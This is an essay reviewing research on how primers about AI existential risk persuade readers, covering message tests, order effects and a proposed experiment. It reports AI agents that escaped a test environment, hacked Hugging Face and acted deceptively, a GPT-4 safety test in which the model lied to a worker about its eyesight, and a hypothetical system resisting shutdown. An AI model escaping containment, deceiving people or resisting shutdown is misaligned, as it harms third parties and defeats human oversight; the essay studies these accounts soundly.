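The AI Impacts poll asked for an estimate of the risk before and after each argument. The share of Wilson's readers who reported more concern was about four times the share of poll respondents who raised their estimate. The two studies used different texts, and people can become more worried about a risk without thinking it more probable, but the way Wilson asked probably explains part of a gap this large. Asking twice also has a drawback, since some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

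Machine-learning researchers liked Cotra's original essay less than nearly all the other pieces that Gates and Burns showed them. After the story, the essay explains training in some detail, so the researchers weren't rating the story alone.

### Does it matter if a writer says that AI "thinks"?

Many critics worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Hou and colleagues tested this in early 2026 by randomly assigning 718 Americans to four groups. Two groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two read about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each technology, one group read articles that used human terms, and the other read the same articles without those terms.

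The packets were seven or eight pages long, and the researchers chose articles that seemed neutral about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

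When the researchers combined the two technologies, the data favoured little or no effect of human terms on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The remaining result, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence is weaker for language models alone, the kind of AI most primers discuss. For them, the data favoured no effect on seven outcomes and were inconclusive on loss of control.

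The researchers also dropped people who failed a reading test. Among those who read about language models, they dropped 25 of the 200 who read the version with human terms and 38 of the 200 who read the plainer version. If the plainer version was harder to follow, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed slightly, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

The researchers included a "Doomsday" packet of alarming articles to check that one reading session could change opinions. It worsened some views of AI, but the data favoured no change in how much its readers blamed users or developers for harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace workers.

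After reading the alarming articles, people also used more human terms when describing a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of about 2.7, and they call a factor of 2.9 weak for another comparison. If the effect is real, an alarming primer may lead readers to think of AI as a kind of person even when the writer avoids describing it as one.

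The experiment gives writers a reason not to spend hours removing words like "thinks" and "decides". It is much less informative about the comparisons themselves. Changing a verb in a neutral article is minor compared with asking someone to picture AI as a dishonest job applicant or as the species that took over from the apes, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of either comparison.

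## Should a primer begin with harms and incidents people already recognise?

A primer that opens with lost jobs, deepfakes or a teenager's attachment to a chatbot starts from something its readers already know or fear. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot doesn't need an analogy between humans and chimpanzees to worry about AI. It is harder to connect these harms to the possibility that humanity loses control of its future. An incident in which a system broke out of a test is much closer to that possibility than lost jobs are, but fewer readers will have heard of it.

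### The case for starting close to home

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for opening with familiar harms. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and he and his co-authors want the public to demand safeguards. They argue that voters can influence a government on issues they consider important, but that lobbyists and officials largely decide other issues. In the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, so a campaigner who starts with either topic can appeal to a worry many people already have.

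Trippenbach and colleagues also appeal to two findings from psychology. The availability heuristic is people's tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come to mind easily. The self-reference effect is their tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can easily picture a lonely child confiding in a chatbot, but an AI takeover has never happened, so nobody can recall one. However, the self-reference effect is mainly a finding about memory, and people can remember an example without being persuaded by it.

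Their other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the 2023 statement by AI scientists. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped three times, each after news reports of a suicide that people linked to a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only after the third case, in August 2025. This suggests that such stories can make people think about regulation, though two of the three apparently didn't.

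The claim that voters don't care much about AI is also becoming outdated. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the previous year. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that by November an American political organisation was putting $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. As people come to care more about AI itself, campaigners have less need to appeal to their interest in other issues.

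### Eighteen messages, best and worst

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each.

Each person answered 15 questions using a method called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling much more often than as the least compelling.

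| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, with the smallest differences between its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | People more often picked these messages as least compelling |
| Mental health | The same, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average |

MaxDiff prevents people from rating everything highly, as they often do on a scale from 1 to 5. It also produces a lot of data. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so this ranking is much less likely to be due to chance than the one in the AI Impacts poll, where about 45 people read each argument.

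In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", which is slightly too strong. The theme was worst or second-worst for most groups but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme's result also depends on only three messages. One of the mental health messages described someone who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three other messages about extinction might have done better than those tested, though they would have needed to do much better to match the messages about jobs.

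### What last place means

Suppose two people see the same four messages. Here are some invented chances that each message would get them to sign a petition:

| Message about | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 90% | 12% |
| Children | 85% | 10% |
| Weapons | 80% | 5% |
| Extinction | 75% | 1% |

Ana and Ben both pick jobs as the most compelling message and extinction as the least, so MaxDiff records the same answer for both. But Ana would probably sign after reading a message about extinction, while Ben almost certainly wouldn't. Respondents must pick a most and a least compelling message in every question, so some messages must score badly even if all 18 would persuade everyone.

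The ranking is even weaker evidence of what people believe. Someone convinced that AI threatens humanity could still prefer a petition about jobs because she thinks it is more likely to achieve something. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. One of the two groups behind the poll campaigns for AI regulation, and "could eventually" is easy to agree with. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans find the danger absurd.

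A study for the website Clearer Thinking avoids the problem of forced choices. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, the same month as the MaxDiff test. The scale ran from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). These are some of the results:

| Place | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
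| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 7 | People ceding more and more control to AI |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

Superintelligence, defined in the study as AI that drastically surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, ranked 13th. But its average score was above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as was the average for every other concern except AI suffering. So people can be worried about a danger that ranks near the bottom of a list. Many of the rankings are also uncertain, since neighbouring concerns often had similar scores.

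The list also shows that people's level of worry depends heavily on how a risk is described. People worried more about gradually ceding control to AI than about superintelligence, although both could leave humanity no longer in charge. Relationships with AI ranked second to last, whereas in the Seismic Foundation's survey more people were concerned about relationships than about jobs. One likely reason is that Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions, which most people may not expect to form. A writer who wants to open with a familiar harm therefore has to choose the wording as well as the harm.

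Travis M. also found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. This raises a question about the advice to make AI personal, since readers may not need to feel personally threatened to take AI seriously.

Jobs ranked first in the MaxDiff test, but warnings about jobs may still not lead to action. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports a study by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang of how people respond to forecasts that transformative AI will arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets. In the Seismic Foundation's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to jobs with politics, and they often saw retraining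 as their own responsibility.

### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that messages about extinction fail partly because they remind people of death. They rely on terror management theory, according to which people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their existing beliefs and values. A reader told that AI could kill everyone would then dismiss the claim because it frightens her, whatever the evidence.

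*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual way to test the theory. Some participants write about their own death, and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic essay more strongly than the others.

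Hundreds of published studies seemed to support the theory, but recent attempts to repeat the classic results have mostly failed. Klein and colleagues ran one of these attempts, Many Labs 4, with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. They were unable to replicate the original finding "under any conditions", according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*. Treger and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect in a series of studies. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed attempts, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

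A pooled analysis is consistent with this. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 results on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and several corrections for this gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

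Another part of the theory has stronger evidence. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially when there is no delay. So a message about extinction may well make people think about dying. But the argument about AI depends on the doubtful claim that people respond by defending their existing beliefs.

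The Seismic Foundation's results don't fit the theory well either. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death on a huge scale, yet it did better than existential risk. The theme of children was among the most effective, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss another difficult case, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed attitudes by depicting a nuclear war. They reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This reply is sensible, but it explains the film's success by familiarity, and a lack of familiarity would also explain why messages about AI fail, without a theory about death.

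There is also direct evidence that people don't simply reject frightening claims about AI. Headlines about existential threats in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the frightening article in Johanna's study both raised people's ratings of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their use of the theory is "inferential" and that nobody has tested it on messages about AI. People could find extinction messages unappealing for simpler reasons, such as thinking extinction is unlikely, underestimating exponential growth, or doubting that a petition could prevent extinction.

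### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

Travis M. also tested whether people become more concerned when they learn more about a danger. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. For instance, the description of superintelligence explained why a system told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off. On average, concern was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale among those who read the longer texts, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. A small effect is still possible, and 74% of participants said they already had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Travis M. suggests that people might become more concerned if a hypothetical danger came true and they learned about it from the news.

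Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also acted deceptively during the incident.

Engagious was then in the middle of testing messages on conservative and liberal men and women. It ran a first round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so that researchers can see which parts of a message they like. The script in favour of safety rules went through four stages:

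1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident
3. Future catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI on its own
4. Government action, including safety tests and a "kill switch"

The second stage is from the August version. In July, Engagious had tried to make the catastrophes believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of what happened at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw the future dangers as fearmongering.

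The incident wasn't the only thing that changed between the rounds:

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophe | Warnings from executives | The Hugging Face incident |
| One of the current problems | AI makes people "dumber" | AI is dehumanising |
| Resemblance to science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Open acknowledgement |

The new claim that AI is dehumanising scored much better than the old one, because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. Participants may have found the rest of the script more believable because they had begun by agreeing with it. Acknowledging science fiction could also have helped by raising an objection before participants did. It seems to have made them think of films too, since they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several others.

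There was no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the incident from the effects of these other changes. Engagious also gives no sample size and no scores for either round in its summary. Its conclusion is plausible, because pointing to something that has happened answers the objection that it could never happen. But the conclusion is the researchers' judgement of what they saw in some focus groups, not a measured effect.

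The focus groups are also weaker evidence for opening with familiar harms than they first appear, because both scripts began with current problems and Engagious didn't test a script without them. In July, conservatives heard about those problems first and still weren't convinced that a catastrophe was plausible. If anything, this suggests that discussing jobs and data centres does little to make existential risk believable, and that a writer who begins with them needs something else to connect them to that risk.

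### The AI that lied to a worker

An incident can also lose much of its force when readers learn how it happened. One example is the lie that opens the 2025 article by 80,000 Hours. An AI system had hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle, and when he asked whether it was a robot, it told him it had poor eyesight.

This story of a machine hiring and tricking a person comes from a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. GPT-4 didn't do this all on its own. It couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher did that for it. The researcher also suggested the website where it could find a worker.

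These details remove the most alarming part of the story, the impression that GPT-4 could carry out such a plan without help. The lie is still real, because nobody told GPT-4 to claim that it had poor eyesight. But a reader who discovers the details may wrongly conclude that the whole story was a trick, and has a reason to distrust the rest of the primer.

The writer can avoid this by including the test conditions from the start:

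> In a 2023 safety test, researchers checked whether an AI system could get past a puzzle that blocks robots. With a researcher's help, it contacted a worker online. When he asked if it was a robot, it falsely said it had poor eyesight.

This version is less exciting, but a sceptic who looks up the test won't find that the writer left anything out. It also narrows the claim to what the story showed, which is that an AI system can deceive someone when this helps it complete a task.

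The Hugging Face incident is less vulnerable to the same problem because, although it also began in a test, the hacked company had not agreed to take part. A writer should still explain the agents' task and how they got out, because readers who hear only that AI "escaped" may imagine a system that wanted its freedom.

Even when incidents are reported well, a reader could also reasonably take them as evidence that people will catch such problems in future, because people found out what the agents had done. The writer then has to explain why more capable systems might be harder to catch, which brings back the argument about misspecified goals.

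### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think a primer shouldn't discuss extinction at all. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. These critics worry that people have limited attention, so discussing an imagined catastrophe leaves less of it for biased algorithms and deepfakes.

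Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with experiments in which people read headlines. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, another 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice. If the critics are right, the people who read about existential threats should have rated immediate harms as less serious than the control group did.

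| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference from control group | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
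| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance. Only the second experiment supports the critics at all. Its participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower after reading about existential threats, but this didn't happen again in the larger third experiment. Most of the other differences are small and in the opposite direction.

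Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones as false. But the experiments measured how serious people consider each harm, while many critics are worried about lawmakers' time, newspaper space and research money. These are limited in a way that concern isn't, since a person can become more worried about both problems at once.

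People may not have thought very hard about the existential headlines. When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, people rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. It is more likely that both kinds of harm seemed serious enough for a high score, or that people had something milder than extinction in mind, than that they think the end of humanity matters about as much as biased algorithms.

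One worry about opening with familiar harms is that readers will think about deepfakes and never get to extinction. Clearer Thinking's data are mildly encouraging. Concern about each of the 16 issues was positively correlated with concern about every other, with an average correlation of 0.48, so someone who is worried about deepfakes is more likely than average to be worried about superintelligence. But this could be because some people are generally more anxious about AI, so it doesn't show that making readers more worried about deepfakes will make them more worried about superintelligence.

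### Support for the wrong remedies

Authors who open with extinction object that familiar harms lead readers to the wrong solutions. Readers naturally support a remedy for the problem they have just read about, and it may do nothing about the one the author is most worried about:

| Opening | Remedy | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Guaranteed jobs for people whom AI replaces | None |
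| Children's attachment to chatbots | Age limits | None |
| Children's attachment to chatbots | Safety tests before release | Some, if the tests also cover dangerous abilities |
| Agents that escape from a test | A duty to report such incidents | Some, because governments would learn of problems sooner |

In a poll reported by Common Dreams, about three quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supported a guaranteed jobs programme for Americans who lose their jobs to AI. The programme may be a good policy, but someone who thinks it solves the problem of AI has misunderstood the purpose of a primer on existential risk.

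Trippenbach and colleagues reply that anger about one harm can lead to laws that reduce many others. After a teenager's death, for example, a government might require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and protect employees who report problems, and these measures could later help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause. They offer the comparison as a way of thinking, not a prediction, and admit that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or parental controls.

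Engagious's focus groups give this argument some support, since even participants who weren't worried about catastrophe backed the proposed safety rules. A campaigner who wants only these rules may not need to mention extinction. But people usually need a much stronger reason to accept a precaution that requires a large sacrifice than one that requires a small sacrifice. Stopping the development of more capable AI would mean giving up large benefits, and it is hard to see why anyone would agree to that because students use chatbots to do their homework.

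Opening with jobs can also hide the author's real concern. If a reader discovers halfway through that the writer is mainly afraid of human extinction, she may feel that the first half was bait. She would have a point, especially if the writer chose jobs because they scored well in a test of messages. A writer who really is worried about both dangers can say so honestly, and one who isn't can still use a familiar harm as a point of contrast:

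> Many people worry that AI will take their jobs or hurt their children. This page is about a different risk, that people could permanently lose control of AI and not survive. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and hacked an unrelated company. People found out what had happened, but future systems may be much better at avoiding detection.

This opening loses some of the advantage of starting with jobs, because readers learn in the second sentence that the subject is extinction. Some who would have stayed for an article about jobs will leave. Those who stay know what the writer is trying to convince them of and get an example relevant to it.

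## Does the order itself matter, and how could it be tested?

An introduction to AI risk can mention extinction in its second sentence or save it for the end. Scores for single arguments don't show which order is better. Suppose people who read only about jobs become more worried than people who read only about misspecified goals. The jobs argument would then be more worrying on its own, but readers of a primer that contains both would see both, whichever came first.

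Arguments can also affect each other. A passage about goals may have little effect on a reader until another passage has convinced her that AI could become extremely capable. Adding an argument doesn't always help, either. *Top 10 reasons* found that a message with only very persuasive reasons worked better than one that also included mildly favourable ones. People seem to average the reasons they read instead of adding them up. If a reader rates two arguments 9 and 8 out of 10, the average is 8.5, and a third argument that she rates 5 lowers it to about 7.3.

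### What AI risk studies have compared instead

Nobody seems to have published a study that randomly varies the order of the same arguments about AI risk, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. AI Impacts, Wilson and Field gave each participant a single text. The machine-learning researchers who rated eight introductory pieces all got them in the same suggested order, and Engagious took its focus groups through fixed stages. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares presented the case for concern before the objections.

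Johanna came closest to testing whether order matters. One of her articles moved from fear to hope, so she would have needed only one more group to read the same paragraphs rearranged from hope to fear.

### Does the first or the last argument win?

Psychologists have studied the order of arguments since at least 1925, when Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" because the arguments people read first had influenced them most. In 1950 Cromwell found the opposite. Researchers now call an advantage for what comes first a primacy effect and an advantage for what comes last a recency effect. As Smith explains in *Primacy/Recency Effects*, later studies have found both effects, and some have found neither.

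Which one appears depends partly on the readers and partly on the circumstances:

| Condition | Favours the first message | Favours the last message |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Readers think hard about the topic | Readers give it little thought |
| Familiarity | Readers know the topic | The topic is new to them |
| Delay | The second message follows at once | About a week passes between the two |
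| Forming an opinion | Readers make one judgement at the end | Readers revise their opinion after each message |

The evidence for involvement includes two experiments in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Wegener, 1994) that varied the order of the messages and how much the topic mattered to participants. *Serial position effect* cites this paper and an older study by Lana for the similar pattern with familiarity. The row on delay comes from a 1959 hypothesis, and Smith describes the support for it as mixed.

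If these findings applied to primers, the last passage would sway an uninterested newcomer more than the opening, if she read that far. But Haugtvedt and Wegener studied opposing messages, while a primer's arguments mostly support the same conclusion.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model helps explain why order matters. In it, evidence shifts people's beliefs more when those beliefs are further from what the evidence supports. Suppose a reader thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely, an argument for the danger closes a fifth of the gap between her estimate and 100%, and an argument against it closes a fifth of the gap down to 0%. The second argument then moves her more in either order. If she reads the argument for the danger first, she goes from 50% to 60% and then down to 48%. If she reads it second, she goes from 50% to 40% and then up to 52%.

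Now suppose she starts at 10% and reads two arguments for the danger, one that closes 20% of the gap and one that closes 10%. She ends at about 35% in either order, after reaching 28% if she reads the stronger argument first or 19% if she reads the weaker one first. In this simple version of the model, order matters only if the arguments conflict.

Research on whether to put the strongest argument first or last is closer to the problem of writing an introduction. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Message* quotes the persuasion specialist O'Keefe, who thinks that building up to the strongest argument may help on average, but that the benefit is "likely so small as to be negligible".

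He gives no figure there, but pooled results for 30 other choices of message design, such as stories or statistics, strong or weak threats, and one side or two, provide a rough guide. Across 1,149 studies, the typical difference in persuasiveness between the two options was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. For 28 of the 30 choices, the results varied so much that either option could plausibly be more persuasive in a new study. Taking the audience or the content of the message into account made the differences only slightly larger or more consistent. The order of arguments wasn't among the 30 choices, but reordering paragraphs is unlikely to have a larger typical effect than rewriting them.

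### How a question can create an order effect

Order effects are sometimes much larger. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy in total. Most participants read two short texts. One described individual studies that had found homeopathy effective, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, participants rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text.

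People who read the favourable studies first were more likely to change their minds. The share who ended up saying that homeopathy doesn't work was 16 percentage points higher than among people who read the texts in the opposite order. The difference was 15 points in the second experiment and 18 in the third. The psychologists think this is because people like to be consistent, so someone who has just called a field of research trustworthy will find it awkward to dismiss that research a minute later.

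In the third experiment, some participants read both texts without rating anything in between. The 18-point advantage disappeared, leaving a 3-point difference in the other direction that wasn't statistically significant. So the order of the texts mattered only when people had to commit themselves by answering a question halfway through.

Asking readers for their opinions after every passage of a primer could therefore create the effect the test is meant to measure. A course that asks for students' views after each unit may create it too. An ordinary article doesn't ask readers to commit to a view, so its order may matter less.

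### Where should objections go?

Research on opposing messages applies most directly to the objections in a primer. In the 1940s, Hovland and colleagues tested messages about the war against Japan. People who already agreed with the message found a one-sided version more convincing, while people who disagreed were more convinced by a version that gave both sides. According to LibreTexts, two-sided messages also work better on more educated audiences.

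Whether a writer refutes an objection seems to matter more than where the objection appears. Reviews by Allen and O'Keefe found that two-sided messages are typically more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, but can be less persuasive if they mention those arguments without refuting them. This fits the AI Impacts poll, in which estimates of the risk fell when participants saw counterarguments without replies. It also fits the homeopathy experiments, where the texts never explained what was wrong with the favourable studies. The version that presented only the scientific consensus changed the most minds, and three of the four versions that included the favourable studies did significantly worse.

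Researchers disagree about where a message should acknowledge the reader's side. Xu and Petty found that doing so at the end made people more open to the other view than doing so at the start. But they measured openness, and people can feel more open without changing their beliefs. The version that began with the acknowledgement also said in the same sentence that the message would explain why face masks are important, so sceptical readers already knew what it would argue.

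### Readers who leave after the first passage

People who stop reading early see only the arguments that come first. There seem to be no published figures on how far people get through introductions to AI risk. An hour-long talk did well in the pilot study of machine-learning researchers, but nobody recorded how many of them watched it to the end. In Field's survey, 24 of the 111 experts had dropped out by the end of a reading that took less than five minutes. He reports only the total, so we can't tell whether more people dropped out with one text than with another.

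Drop-out can make order important even if there is no order effect in the psychological sense. Suppose a primer has five passages that would raise a reader's estimate of the risk by 9 points in total, in any order. Passage A is responsible for 3 of those points and passage B for only 1, but B makes more people want to continue. For simplicity, everyone who continues reads to the end:

| | Opens with A | Opens with B |
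|---|---|---|
| Rise from the opening | 3 points | 1 point |
| Visitors who read on | 20% | 60% |
| Further rise among those who read on | 6 points | 8 points |
| Average rise among all visitors | 4.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Average rise if everyone had to finish | 9 points | 9 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the less persuasive passage could be the better opening. A survey that paid everyone to finish would find no difference between the two versions.

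Drop-out also makes results hard to interpret if researchers count only the people who finish. Suppose half of 100 readers put the risk at 5% and half at 45%, for an average of 25%. If an alarming opening drives away 30 of the readers who said 5%, the average among the remaining 70 is about 34%. The opening appears to have raised readers' estimates by about 9 points, although nobody changed their mind.

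### A test with five passages

A good test would keep the content the same and change only the order. It could work like this:

1. Write five passages of about 120 words, one for each of the five opening arguments.
2. Ask participants to estimate the risk before they read anything.
3. Choose each person's first passage at random, then put the other four in random order.
4. Let people stop reading whenever they like, and pay them for answering the questions whether or not they finish.
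5. Ask the questions immediately after the reading and again four weeks later.

Five passages can appear in 120 orders, 24 for each opening. If the order is shuffled randomly, no opening has the advantage of always being followed by a particularly good passage. But each passage has to make sense alone, so none can begin with "therefore" or refer to an earlier example, and so the results would apply less well to a primer that builds its argument step by step.

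By paying people who stop early, researchers can include them in the results. They can then group everyone by the passage they started with, compare the groups, and record how many passages each person read.

The questions should cover more than the estimated risk. Participants could also explain in their own words why a very capable AI system might be dangerous, and graders who don't know which order each participant read could score the explanations. Participants could also say how confident they are in their estimates. At the Harvard event, confidence rose by 0.30 on a five-point scale across the whole audience but by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the topic. An opening is a doubtful improvement if it makes newcomers more confident without helping them understand the argument.

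The experiment should also include people who read only one passage, which would show how well each argument works alone without interrupting anyone else's reading, and a control group that reads five passages on an unrelated subject. If all the orders have the same effect, the control group would show whether the primer worked equally well in every order or didn't work at all.

The follow-up matters because the immediate ranking may not last. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled studies of the "sleeper effect", in which people who read a message alongside a reason to distrust it become more persuaded over time. This happened when both the arguments and the reason for distrust made a strong first impression. A reader who distrusts AI executives might dismiss their warnings at first but find them more convincing a month later. An immediate test would then underestimate the effect of an opening that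 quotes executives.

### How many people would the test need?

The number depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. A natural starting point is 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts poll. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of people needed for each opening is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

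The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. SD is the standard deviation of the changes in people's estimates, or how much those changes vary from person to person. If the SD is 15 points, the test needs about 2,090 people for each opening, or about 10,450 for all five. Hoes and Gilardi recruited about that many, so the test would be expensive but possible.

The 15 points are an assumption, because AI Impacts doesn't report a standard deviation. The assumption is plausible for changes in people's estimates. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, and if each of the others had moved by about 25 points, the standard deviation would have been just under 15. It is probably too low for the estimates themselves, which ranged widely. The assumption has a large effect on the result:

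| Assumed standard deviation | People per opening | People for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 930 | 4,600 |
| 15 points | 2,090 | 10,450 |
| 20 points | 3,720 | 18,600 |
| 25 points | 5,810 | 29,000 |

Testing five openings also means comparing ten pairs, so one pair could easily look different by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten. With a standard deviation of 15, the test would then need about 3,540 people per opening, or 17,700 altogether. If 30% of participants didn't return after four weeks, the researchers would need to recruit about 25,300. The control and single-passage groups would add to these totals.

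Even this many people may not be enough, because the 1.3 points are the average rise after reading a single argument, and the difference between two orders of the same arguments is probably smaller. If it were half as large, the study would need four times as many people, or about 41,800 for all five openings before any correction.

A writer may not care about a one-point difference, however. Detecting a 3-point difference, about the typical size for other choices of message design, would take only about 390 people per opening, so a writer choosing between two openings would need fewer than 800 people in total.

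Drop-out is easier to study. If about half of readers finish, roughly 1,560 people per opening would be enough to detect a difference between finishing rates of 50% and 55%. A popular website could run this test on its ordinary visitors by randomly varying the first passage and recording how far they scroll. This would measure how people read when nobody is paying them, though not what they believe afterwards.

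### Should writers choose an opening for its effect?

Some people would object to using the results of such a test. In a forum argument prompted by the pilot study of machine-learning researchers, one commenter suggested starting with ideas that researchers already accept, which might make them more receptive to arguments about existential risk months later. Another found this frightening. A technique for making people receptive works as well for false conclusions as for true ones, and writers who use it may start choosing arguments because they are convincing, whether or not they are true.

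The first commenter replied that he had never suggested making claims he couldn't fully stand behind. He said he would be happy for someone who thinks AI is not an existential risk to treat him the same way, starting with points that made sense to him and giving him time to consider what followed. He also thought suggesting a topic was more respectful than pushing for a conclusion, because people who think about the topic for themselves may discover that the writer is wrong.

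The worry is serious. A writer who tests twenty openings and keeps the most popular may end up with a poor argument, as the music argument's rating in the AI Impacts poll suggests. Including only sentences she endorses doesn't completely solve this, since she can still mislead readers by choosing which true sentences they see. But every primer has to open with something, and a writer who refuses to test openings still chooses one, probably because it appeals to her.

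Changing the order is less risky than leaving arguments out, because people who finish the primer see everything, but it can still be unfair. The increase in persuasion over time that Kumkale and Albarracín describe was stronger when the reason for distrust came after the message. A writer could quote an executive's warning at the start and mention only at the end that his company sells AI. Every sentence would be true, but the warning could become more persuasive as the reason to doubt it lost its force. Readers who stopped early would never see that reason.

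A writer can reduce the conflict between truth and effect by choosing the opening after which the most readers can explain the argument, including those who reject it. Readers who understand a bad argument are more likely to notice what is wrong with it, so this standard helps a mistaken writer less.
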